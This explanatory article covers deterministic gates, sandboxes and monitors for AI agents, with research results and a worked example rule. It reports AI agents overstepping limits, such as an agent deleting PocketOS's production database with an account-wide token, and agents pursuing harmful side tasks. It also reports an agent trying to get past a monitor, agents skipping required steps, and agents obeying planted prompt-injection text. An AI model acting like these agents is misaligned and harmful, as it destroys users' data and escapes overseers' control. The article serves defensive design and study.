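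Anthropic's guide to hooks refers readers to sandboxing for limiting which files a command can write. Programs normally open and create files through the operating system, so a limit set there applies to the shell and the scripts it starts, whatever the command's text. The team could keep src/ read-only for the agent until someone approves the design note, then restart the agent with wider limits.

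The operating system doesn't track design notes, so a person or another program has to change the limits at the right moment. A read-only folder also blocks repairs to existing files, even though the team's rule permits them. The harness may also let some commands run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's documentation mentions requests to do this, which the harness's own checks flag. If a user can approve such a request, the sandbox works partly as an approval prompt.

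### Checking effects instead of commands

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), a research system built mainly at Google and Google DeepMind, is designed to combine the coverage of a sandbox with rules that people can read. It runs each shell command in a temporary layer on top of the real files, rather than predicting from the command's text what it will do. Tether records the command's requests to the operating system and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy, a program that relays traffic. It then translates the record into a short list of actions, such as reading, creating or copying a file, and checks them against the rules. If the rules permit every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the layer.

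The researchers' own example shows why the text of a command is a poor basis for a rule. An agent may upload a public status report to an outside site, but it must not upload the company's inventory. It takes three steps:

1. It uploads the report.
2. It copies the inventory into the file that holds the report.
3. It uploads the report again with exactly the same command.

A rule based on the text has to treat both uploads the same way. Tether gives every file a label, such as public or sensitive, and passes the label along when data moves. It allows an upload only if the file is labeled public. After the copy, the report is labeled sensitive, so Tether permits the first upload and refuses the second.

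The src/ rule would be nearly as short in this form. It would block the creation of any file under src/, whether through the Write tool or the shell, as long as both go through the monitor. However, Tether's rules can refer to labels and lists of files or addresses, but not to an approved design note, so some other program would have to record the approval and change the policy.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recordings of coding agents from two existing benchmarks. In some recordings the agent did only its main task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. They replayed each recording and compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews proposed actions. They ran Auto Mode with its default rules and again with Tether's policy included in its instructions.

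| Monitor | Harmful recordings stopped (of 344) | Harmless recordings wrongly stopped (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The perfect score covers only recordings in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether can trace and interpret, a selection that favours Tether over Auto Mode. The researchers also refined the policy over several rounds by testing it on benchmark recordings, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar tasks. And no system of this kind can stop some harmful actions. An agent that is allowed to edit a file can put malicious code in it, and the system can't distinguish that edit from a harmless one. The researchers estimate that 28.2% of recordings in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would need a check that can judge content.

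Both the rules and the tracing caused false blocks. Of the 74 harmless recordings that Tether stopped, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and seven involved contact with an undeclared outside address. A team might want to know about both. The other 17 involved broad searches that happened to open secret files. Tether can't detect whether the agent used the contents of those files, so it treats them as used and restricts what the agent does next.

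These were recordings, so the agent couldn't react to a refusal, and the 4.7% doesn't measure how often a live agent would have found an acceptable alternative and finished the job.

The researchers ran a live test in which an agent tried to get past the monitor on ten small tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as the researchers found and repaired gaps in the tracing. The first version missed some routes even though complete mediation was the goal from the start. A team that writes its own hook in an afternoon will probably miss more.

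Tether also shows that a policy can be hard to write even when its rules are easy to state. The benchmark policy has 24 rules plus lists of exceptions, and each task needed its own settings for sensitive files and permitted addresses. The tracing tool noticeably slowed the experiments. For a single rule about src/, a hook combined with a sandbox may be enough.

### The PocketOS deletion

All the gates described so far are on the computer where the agent runs. When the agent sends a request to another company's server, the result depends on the credential sent with it and on what the server allows.

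PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, PocketOS lost its production database, the one its customers relied on, on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an AI agent deleted the database and all its volume-level backups with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them, and that the deletion took nine seconds. A volume is a unit of disk storage. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Tom's Hardware, it was working on a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into an obstacle and deleted a Railway volume.

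The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's answer when he asked it why it had done this. A language model generates an explanation of its earlier actions the same way it generates any other text, from the conversation so far, and a question about a disaster makes an apology likely. The answer may be accurate, but it can't establish why the model made the request. The request, the credential and the server's response are much better evidence.

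Railway's account of these events agrees with Crane's on the main points. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes on the company's blog that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and used it to call Railway's API, the interface through which programs send instructions to the service. A token is a string of characters that proves who is making a request. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) adds that the token was on a developer's machine and that its permissions covered the whole account, not just the staging system where the agent was working.

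The server had no rule for refusing the request. As Abdelwahab describes, the API had always checked the credential and then carried out the instruction. Automatic deployment scripts depend on this, and the agent got the same response as a script would have. Nothing in the request showed that the sender was an agent or that its task concerned only staging.

Railway already protected against this kind of accident, but only in its website's dashboard, where a customer who deleted a volume had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that another customer had lost on 13 April, an employee quotes the API documentation's warning: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." Like whatever written rules the PocketOS agent had been given, this warning couldn't block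 a request.

After the incident, Railway recovered the data and changed the API so that it also holds deleted volumes for 48 hours. The server still accepts the request, so this isn't a gate, and a customer's service would probably still go down when its database disappeared. But the change covers every caller on both routes, and the server doesn't have to distinguish an agent from a script. PocketOS couldn't have made this change itself, but it could have chosen which tokens to keep on its developers' machines.

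Other gates might have stopped the request earlier. A hook on shell commands could have blocked it if the command's text had named the deletion. A sandbox could have blocked all contact with Railway if the task didn't need it. Otherwise, it would have had trouble distinguishing a harmless request from a deletion, because web traffic is normally encrypted. Even Tether decrypts such traffic only for the simulated services in its tests. Railway's server was the one place certain to receive the instruction in readable form, along with the credential.

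The server could have refused the request if the token had been narrower. But the permissions of every token the agent can find matter, including tokens nobody meant it to have. An agent running under a developer's account can usually read whatever the developer can, and it may use a token it finds, as OpenCode did in Dhuri's experiment.

The team in the example can enforce its deployment rule this way by keeping any credential that can deploy off the agent's computer. A missed shell command or a crashed hook then matters little, because the server will refuse the request. The continuous-integration server can hold the credential and deploy only after the tests pass. The src/ rule has no such outer gate, so the team has to rely on the hook and the sandbox.

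## How a gate decides that a prerequisite is met

The team's hook leaves the real decision to a program called `approval-check`, which must answer yes or no every time the agent asks to create a file under src/. For many rules, such a program only has to look at how things stand at that moment. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate of this kind as a function:

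```
gate(tool name, arguments, current state) → allow or reject
```

The function is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result. It doesn't call a language model, and it reads the state without changing it. If a team has several gates, the harness runs them in order before it executes the call, and the first rejection blocks the call.

A gate can check a rule if the tool call's arguments and the current state show whether the rule is met. For example, it can enforce "Never change the number of passengers on a booking" by comparing the request with the booking. It can't check "Waive the fee if the customer has a good reason", because no record shows which reasons are good.

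### Four gates for an airline agent

Reddy and colleagues tested such gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A language model plays a customer who wants to book, change or cancel a flight. The agent has a written airline policy and tools that change a booking database.

The tools don't enforce the policy. If the agent asks to cancel a booking that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel, the tool cancels it and reports success, much as Railway's server carried out the deletion at PocketOS. In 78% of the failures with gpt-4o-mini, an older low-cost OpenAI model, the database ended up wrong but no tool had returned an error.

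The researchers wrote four gates based on the policy. They later checked each refusal against the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a refusal as correct if the reference solution also avoids the call, and as a false block if it makes the call.

| Gate | What it refuses | Refusals checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that isn't eligible because of its fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken | 161 | 100% |
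| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage | Baggage changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy | 42 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Any change to the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

The agent attempted each of 50 tasks five times without gates and five times with the four gates. It succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without gates and 105 of 250 (42.0%) with them. It also became more consistent, solving 13 tasks in all five runs instead of 4. A replication with new random seeds and 15 runs per task found almost the same gain in success rate, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

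If the gates caused this gain, it should appear mainly in tasks where they refused something. They did so in 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose by 19.2 percentage points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5.0 points. Weighting each figure by its share of the tasks gives the overall gain:

```
26/50 × 19.2  +  24/50 × 5.0  =  10.0 + 2.4  =  12.4 points
```

The 5.0-point difference is not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −5.0 to +14.2). A real effect in this group would also be hard to explain, because a call that no gate refuses runs exactly as it would without gates. The difference is most likely due to chance. The sorting of tasks may have added to it, because a task was put in this group if the agent happened to try nothing forbidden in its five gated runs, and those were probably good runs anyway.

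### One good gate and one bad one

A deterministic gate can be consistently wrong, because it gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same request. Of the baggage gate's 42 refusals, 40 blocked a change that the reference solution makes. Nothing in its output distinguished it from the cancellation gate, which made no false blocks. The baggage gate was part of the suite that produced the headline result, and Reddy and colleagues found its fault only by checking the refusals.

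The paper attributes almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate, but the evidence for this is weaker than the perfect score suggests. In tests that removed one gate at a time from a larger set of five, success fell only without the cancellation gate, and by just 2 points, far less than the total gain of 12. Removing the passenger-count gate, which had also made no false blocks, raised success by 4 points. The paper gives no margins of error for these changes, so some may be noise.

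The cancellation gate's strength shows more clearly in a task where the customer gives false information about the booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the gates, two OpenAI models handled this correctly in all 16 runs. Without them, no configuration did so in more than 1 of 16. The gate used facts from the database, which the customer's claims couldn't change.

The researchers also tested the same four gates with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model that OpenAI has since superseded. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, and in 43 of 250 runs the model still attempted at least one change that the gates blocked. The researchers didn't replicate this result, and the confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. On three tasks where the gates blocked something, the model did worse than it had before the gates were added, which suggests that gates chosen for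 one model can hinder another.

Gates did not help where the tools already enforced the rules. In the benchmark's retail tasks, a tool that receives a forbidden request returns an error and changes nothing. On eight of those tasks, 40 of 64 runs succeeded without gates and 37 of 64 succeeded with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that made a gate refuse corrected requests the tool would have accepted. On a second benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a gate that checked whether each requested tool existed refused no requests in 200 tasks.

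The gates succeeded in only one domain, and the researchers used the same 50 tasks to write and test them. They didn't test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have produced some of the gain. This could not have helped with the lying customer, because the model knew the rule but lacked the facts, but it might have helped in other cases.

### When the order of events matters

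Unlike the other three gates, the read-before-write gate needs a record of the agent's earlier calls. An airline's database shows a booking's fare and passengers, but it doesn't normally show what the agent has read, so the harness has to keep that record. Most rules that contain "before", "after" or "until" also need one, including both of the team's rules.

For the src/ rule, the gate has to distinguish four states, which are the rows of this table. Each column shows what happens in those states when a particular event occurs.

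| State | Agent edits the note | Reviewer approves the note | Agent asks to create a file under src/ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | Becomes "note written" | Can't happen | Reject |
| Note written | No change | Becomes "note approved" | Reject |
| Note approved | Becomes "edited after approval" | No change | Allow |
| Edited after approval | No change | Becomes "note approved" | Reject |

The case in the bottom row is easy to forget. A gate that only checks whether an approval ever happened would treat it like the row above and let the agent build a design that nobody had agreed to. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, if the agent revises the note as it learns more about the code.

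The team can avoid the problem by tying each approval to the exact text that the reviewer approved. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing a single character produces a different string. If the approval record includes the hash of the approved note, `approval-check` can be very short:

```
record = latest approval of this note, from the review system
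allow only if a record exists
   and record.hash == hash of the note as it is now
```

This comparison gives the right answer for all four rows. The gate no longer has to follow the sequence of events, because it can check the current note against a stored record of the approved text. If the agent undoes its edit, the note matches the approved text again and the gate opens, which is probably what the team wants.

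The hash has to come from the text that the reviewer read. If the agent edits the note while the reviewer is reading it, and the review system computes the hash when the reviewer clicks "approve", the record will cover a version that nobody has reviewed.

Tying approval to exact text also causes false blocks. Correcting a spelling mistake in the note closes the gate until the reviewer approves the note again. The team could reduce these blocks by hashing only the sections that describe the design, but then it has to be sure that nothing important appears in the other sections.

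### Who records the approval

None of this helps if the agent can write the approval record itself. The gate would still compare two strings, but the rule would again depend on the agent choosing not to record an approval that nobody gave.

For some rules, evidence from the agent's side is enough. Cheezy World's *Prose-Only Enforcement Is Unreliable. Mechanical Gating Works*, a blog post by the developer of Stride, describes an example from that tool, which manages tasks shared by people and agents. Agents were supposed to begin every task through a main procedure that checked prerequisites and prepared the environment, but they kept going straight to an inner procedure for claiming tasks, despite warnings in capital letters. The main procedure now writes a marker file when it starts, and a hook blocks the six inner procedures if that file is missing or more than four hours old.

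This suits Stride's problem, because the agents were skipping a step and the marker shows that the step has begun. But the marker is an ordinary file that the agent's own workflow creates, so the post goes too far in saying that the hook makes bypassing the procedure impossible. For the same reason, a marker like this would be poor evidence that a person had approved a design.

The team's approval record should therefore come from an account that the agent can't use, such as the reviewer's account on the code-hosting service. The agent's credential should let it read approvals but not create them. The same separation protected the cancellation gate from the lying customer.

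### Rules about the sequence of calls

A state table works well for one rule, but a team with dozens of rules about order would want to write each one in a line and have a program track them all. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Agent-C to do this and describe it in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. Agent-C keeps a trace, a list of every tool call so far with its inputs, output and the relevant state at the time.

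One of their examples comes from an online shop whose policy requires the agent to identify a customer before doing anything else. In a test, a customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number. The agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without identifying her, although a language model was checking its actions against the policy. Agent-C's rule for this case says, in simplified form:

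```
before get_order_details(order):
    an earlier find_user_id_by_email must have found a user
    and that user must be the owner of this order
```

The last line serves the same purpose as the hash in the approval record. Without it, the gate would check only that an identification took place earlier in the session, so any identified customer could read anyone's order. A rule about the sequence of events usually has to specify which earlier event counts, not just require one of the right kind.

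When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to a copy of the trace and translates that copy and the rules into logical formulas. It then runs a solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together. If no continuation of the session could satisfy the rules, Agent-C discards the call and makes the model generate another, up to a fixed number of attempts. Agent-C looks for an acceptable call before sending anything to the tools, whereas a hook returns its refusal to the model as the result of a call.

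Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used. Each cell shows the agent's result without Agent-C, then with it.

| Model and tasks | Runs that followed the policy | Runs that followed it and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
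| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

The Agent-C paper also introduces 17 retail tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Sonnet 4.5 granted the request in 5 of them on its own and in none with Agent-C.

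The 100% follows from the design, since Agent-C never releases a call that breaks its rules. Its significance depends on the quality of the rules and the accuracy of the trace. For example, some of the shop's rules require the customer's explicit confirmation. For these, the researchers gave the agent an extra tool that only records the customer's approval in the trace. The agent calls this tool itself, so the entry shows that the agent reported a confirmation but doesn't prove that the customer gave one.

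The gains in completed tasks are more informative, and they are large only for the weaker model. Agent-C's checking also increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds for Qwen3-32B, an open model.

### Rules about where information came from

Sometimes a gate cannot distinguish a legitimate action from a harmful one by checking the current state or the order of calls. Suppose an agent has to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary, but the document contains planted text telling the agent to send internal files to an outside address. Reading files and sending email are both part of the job, so an email that follows the planted text is harmful only because of what went into it.

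Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a system called FORGE that records which earlier messages and tool results could have influenced each action. Their rule for the email is a single line in Datalog, a language for stating logical rules:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE denies an action that would send sensitive data outside the organisation if untrusted content influenced the action. Further rules pass the "untrusted" and "sensitive" labels along, so an email is tainted if an untrusted document influenced it through any number of intermediate messages. Tether labels files in a similar way, but FORGE follows influence through the agent's conversation and from one agent to another.

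In a small test, GPT-4.1 mini sent the secret file to the attacker in all five runs despite a written instruction not to leak data. When FORGE enforced this rule, no secret file leaked in five runs, and the agent still completed a harmless email task every time.

FORGE can't observe influence directly, because whether a document affected an email depends on what the agent would have written without it, and a single run can't show that. FORGE therefore assumes that everything in the model's prompt influenced everything the model produced from it. This way it catches every influence that passes through the prompt, but it also stops harmless actions by an agent that happened to read something untrusted.

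The drawback is visible in a larger test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions. All three agents in the table used GPT-4o and saw the user's request again after each round of tool results.

| Rules that FORGE enforced | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| No consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% |
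| Each action must match what the user asked for, with a target from an acceptable source | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The middle row is slightly simplified, since that policy also restricts where confidential information can go. Both policies stopped nearly all attacks, but the more selective one let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks. The selective policy still prevented about a quarter of the work the agent could do without FORGE.

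Palumbo and colleagues also ran FORGE on τ²-bench with three models from different companies. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests. GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5% on the airline tasks. This makes Reddy and colleagues' GPT-5.2 result more believable, although it isn't a replication, because the rules and the simulated customer were different. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell slightly with FORGE, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

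### Scans and approvals in FORGE

The researchers also used FORGE on a coding agent, with a rule much like the team's deployment rule. The agent can't push code to the shared repository until security scanners have passed every edit. A scan covers only the edits made before it ran, so any later change requires another scan. This matches the bottom row of the approval table, with a scanner in place of the reviewer.

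In a demonstration of FORGE, the agent adds a search page to a small web service and leaves a security hole that lets visitors run commands on the database. The unit tests pass because none of them checks for it. FORGE blocks the push and returns a message naming the missing scan. The agent runs the scanner, finds the hole and repairs the code. The scans then pass and the push goes through. This is one worked scenario, not a measurement, and the gate lets through any fault its scanners miss.

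FORGE takes its evidence that a prerequisite is met from the scanner's own output and ignores what the agent says about it. Another rule withholds an unreleased product's results from an outside client until a vice president approves their release through a separate tool. If the vice president doesn't answer, the results aren't sent.

An approval also needs limits on whom it covers and for how long. In a test with a group of agents that study the side effects of drugs, each agent needed a supervisor's approval before it could query a US government database of drug labels. FORGE tied every approval to one agent in one session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With it, they made none and still answered all 15 questions correctly. Limiting approval to one session would suit the team's src/ rule badly, because work on a feature may take several sessions and the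 design note stays valid throughout. But approval of the invoice note shouldn't let the agent create files for another feature.

FORGE's guarantee depends on complete mediation and on the accuracy of the facts the monitor reads. Someone also has to translate the policy into rules, by hand or with a language model's help.

### What stopping an action can't achieve

With Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 broke no airline rules but completed fewer than half of its tasks, partly because of a limit that applies to every gate, however well written.

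*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program's actions one by one and stopping the program if the next action would break the policy. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point, so that a monitor with a record of the actions so far can stop the program just before that point. Access rules that depend on earlier events are safety properties.

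"No deployment before the tests pass" is a safety property because any violation would be a particular deploy command, which the gate can refuse. A gate cannot enforce "The tests will pass eventually", which is not a safety property. However long the agent has gone without a passing test, it might still succeed later, and stopping it would only ensure that the tests never pass. An agent that does nothing complies with both of the team's rules.

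This limit applies to Agent-C's rules of the form "after opening a file, close it". Such a rule never justifies refusing a call, because the agent could always close the file later. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C can only end the session and mark it as an error.

Schneider's monitor ends the whole program, while an agent's gate refuses one call and lets the agent continue. *More Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that can suppress single actions or insert new ones. These monitors can enforce more policies than one that can only stop the program. A harness that could insert actions might respond to a deploy request by running the tests itself, so the team would know that the tests had run on the code about to ship.

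That still wouldn't make the code pass or ensure that the tests are good. The gate receives a "passed" result, which doesn't show how much the tests check. In one case in Dhuri's experiment, Codex CLI's own tests passed but most of the hidden ones failed. Schneider's result gives no reason to expect that a gate would have produced better tests.

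## Turning written policy into gate rules

Someone has to translate a written rule before a gate can enforce it, because people write policies for readers who fill in what the text leaves out. Suppose a team's rules file says "Get the design note approved before writing any files." A new colleague would understand that the note itself is exempt. A gate that applied the sentence literally would block the note too, leaving nothing to approve.

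An engineer can write each gate by hand, as Reddy and colleagues did for their airline agent, but this takes time for every rule and every policy change. A language model can translate the policy much faster. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often such translations go wrong. Its system, also called NOMOS, turns a policy document into a deterministic gate.

### Four passes from document to gate

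NOMOS works in four passes, and only the second uses a language model:

1. **Parse** splits the policy into clauses.
2. **Extract** asks the model to turn each clause into candidate rules. It does this five times, because the model's answers vary.
3. **Resolve** checks each candidate for known defects, repairs or rejects the defective ones, and drops rules that appeared in only a minority of the five runs.
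4. **Materialize** writes the remaining rules to a file, each with the policy sentence it came from, and reports every repair and rejection.

A finished rule consists of a condition and the tools it applies to. For example, the policy "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights while the cabin is basic economy. Other rules block a tool until a condition is met, such as the user having confirmed a booking.

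Rules that block "until" a condition is met and rules that block "while" a condition holds handle missing facts differently. A rule that blocks until the user confirms keeps blocking if no confirmation is on record, but a rule that blocks while a cabin is basic economy lets the call through if the cabin is unknown. NOMOS therefore prefers the "until" form for confirmations and authorisations.

The model can only choose conditions from a list that a person wrote in advance, and a small program evaluates each one. The list for three customer-service domains has 34 conditions. When the model could write rules freely, some were reversed and blocked what the policy allowed. The fixed list ended that problem, but someone still has to foresee which conditions a policy will need.

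### The rule that blocked its own prerequisite

The policy for an online shop requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. The rule also blocked the two tools that look up user IDs, so the agent could never authenticate anyone.

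NOMOS finds this defect by comparing the list of tools that the rule blocks with the list of tools that can satisfy its condition. If a tool is on both, NOMOS removes it from the blocked list. The repaired rule still protects the customer's orders but lets the agent use the lookups.

The other checks are about as simple. The table shows their results on the candidates for the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Reddy and colleagues also used.

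| Defect | What a gate would do with the rule | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It blocks a tool needed to satisfy it | Block all the guarded tools forever | 0 | 4 |
| It requires confirmation for read-only tools | Ask for approval to look up a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| Its condition needs information that the tool call doesn't contain | Block permanently or never apply | 8 | 1 |
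| No tool in the domain can satisfy it | Block permanently | 5 | 0 |
| It covers every tool when the condition applies only to some | Interfere with unrelated work | 11 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **29 (37%)** | **7 (13%)** |

The model's defective candidate rules named real tools and came from real policy sentences, so a person skimming the list could easily approve them.

The percentages don't show how many different rules were defective, because the model read the same policy five times and a mistake it made in every run counts five times. A separate test is easier to interpret because it used one fixed set of candidates for each domain. With all the checks switched off, the candidates produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not work, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not work. With the checks on, none of the rules had these faults.

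A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. One of its airline rules required authentication before the agent could use any of the 14 tools, but the airline domain has no authentication tool. The gate would have blocked every call if the checks had not removed the rule.

NOMOS checks each rule separately, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules. For example, if a design note needs a ticket number and the ticket system requires an approved design note before issuing that number, each rule looks fine on its own, but an agent can't satisfy both.

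### Replaying old conversations

A rule can pass all these checks and still misstate the policy. While developing NOMOS, Yu and colleagues compiled a telecom policy that requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

NOMOS finds such rules by replaying recorded conversations from an agent that worked without a gate. It selects the conversations in which the agent completed its task and counts how many of the agent's calls each rule would have refused. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition guarded the tool that reconnects a phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The researchers could therefore remove the condition from the payment tool and keep it on the reconnection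 tool.

NOMOS flags a rule for a tool if the rule would have refused at least 90% of that tool's calls in successful conversations. This check needs no new test cases or language model, and a team with a few weeks of agent logs could run the same check on its own hooks.

The telecom rule led the researchers to add the replay, so finding it again doesn't show how many other bad rules the method would catch. The replay flagged nothing in the airline and retail rules, but at least one airline rule was wrong. The policy lets customers with basic economy tickets change their cabin as long as they keep the same flights, but the compiled rule blocks every use of the tool that makes this change. In a sample of refusals, all 15 attempts this rule blocked were cabin-only changes, and at least four were blocked wrongly. The other attempts may have been improper for reasons the rule doesn't cover.

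The researchers' hand-written rules for scoring the experiment contained the same mistake, so people can apparently also miss an exception stated in a different sentence from the rule.

A recorded conversation also can't show how the agent would have reacted to being blocked. In the replay, one airline rule blocked 5 of 6 bookings because the customer's confirmation had already been used for an earlier change. A live agent could have asked the customer to confirm again.

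### Where the gate gets its facts

NOMOS takes facts only from the results of tool calls and from what the user writes. It ignores what the agent says about either. If planted text persuades the agent that "the user has approved this transfer", the agent may repeat the claim, but the gate still has no approval on record. Agent-C was weaker here because the agent itself recorded the customer's confirmation.

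Each confirmation covers one attempt. In one recorded case, a customer agreed to a booking, but the agent's first call failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without asking, the gate refused, and the agent passed the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend this refusal because an agent that retries without asking can depart from what the customer approved. The customer would probably have considered it a false block. Tying the confirmation to the details of the booking, as the hash ties an approval to the design note, might have allowed a harmless retry.

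A gate that ignores what the agent says can still act on unreliable facts. It relies on the records that tools return, so a rule that allows payments to anyone in the transaction history is only as safe as that history. The gate also has to interpret what the user writes. For some rules, NOMOS looks for verbs such as "update" or "pay" to decide whether the user asked for a change. It refused one legitimate calendar entry because the user had written "add an event" and "add" was not on its list.

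### Fewer violations and some lost work

Yu and colleagues used Gemma, a 26-billion-parameter open model from Google, as both the agent and the simulated customer. They scored the results with separate hand-written rules, because scoring a gate by its own rules would prove very little.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to stored data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
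| Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The airline agent made far fewer changes with the gate, which refused 226 attempts. This didn't make the agent less useful, because most of the changes it no longer made had broken the policy. Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant, but the airline agent did become significantly more likely to complete a task in all of two, three or four runs.

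The violation rates without a gate depend heavily on how one reads the confirmation rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever the agent made a second change on the same "yes". If one "yes" covers everything the agent has just proposed, the rates without a gate are 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, and the gate still lowers them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 involved two policy clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule. A missing rule causes no refusal and no error message, so someone has to compare the finished rules with the policy to notice the gap.

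The effect on legitimate work was much larger in some parts of AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote one for each part. They revised the banking policy after seeing that its first version obstructed ordinary tasks.

| Part of the benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without → with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with gate |
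|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Workspace (email, files, calendar) | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack (team chat) | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The main rule behind these results allows the agent to act only on targets that the user named, such as a recipient or a web address. Bank customers usually name the person they want to pay, or have paid them before. But in a team chat, someone may ask the agent to summarise the article Bob posted, and the agent only learns its address by reading Bob's message. The rule can't distinguish that address from one in a planted instruction, so it blocks both. A better compiler wouldn't help, because the rule is already being enforced as written.

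Outsiders can't yet repeat the whole experiment. The researchers' company, Corners, has published the rules and the scoring program but not NOMOS itself.

### Compiling a project's rules file

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. ContextCov reads a rules file such as AGENTS.md and uses language models to write a check for each rule. Before the checks are written, it adds the context that a human reader gets from the headings. For example, "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests, so the check doesn't require pytest (a Python testing tool) outside them.

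ContextCov uses a different kind of check for each kind of rule. For a rule about commands, it puts a small program in front of the real command. If a rules file forbids `npm run compile`, the agent's attempt to run it fails with a message that quotes the rule. For a rule about code style, ContextCov analyses the structure of the source code. For a rule about which parts of a program may depend on each other, it maps the dependencies. The style and dependency checks examine code the agent has already written and send violations back for correction, so they don't prevent the edit itself.

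Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. The projects had no suitable rules files, so a language model wrote them from the existing documentation and settings.

| What the agent received | Final patches with no violations | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Rules file and comments from a model critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Rules file and ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

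ContextCov used its own checks to determine which patches had no violations. One group of agents had up to five rounds to satisfy those checks, and the other groups never saw them, so a large gap between the groups was almost certain. The result shows that agents usually correct a violation when a program reports it, but the share of patches that complied with what the rules meant could differ from 88.3%.

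The figure for the model critic is also hard to interpret. The paper reports 151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 violations both when ContextCov's checks score those patches and when the critic does. The match may be a coincidence or a mix-up between the two scores.

The increase in fixed bugs is better evidence, because it was measured by the benchmark's own tests. The increase is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), although Sharma made three such comparisons and didn't adjust for that. At least the checks don't seem to have stopped the agents from fixing bugs.

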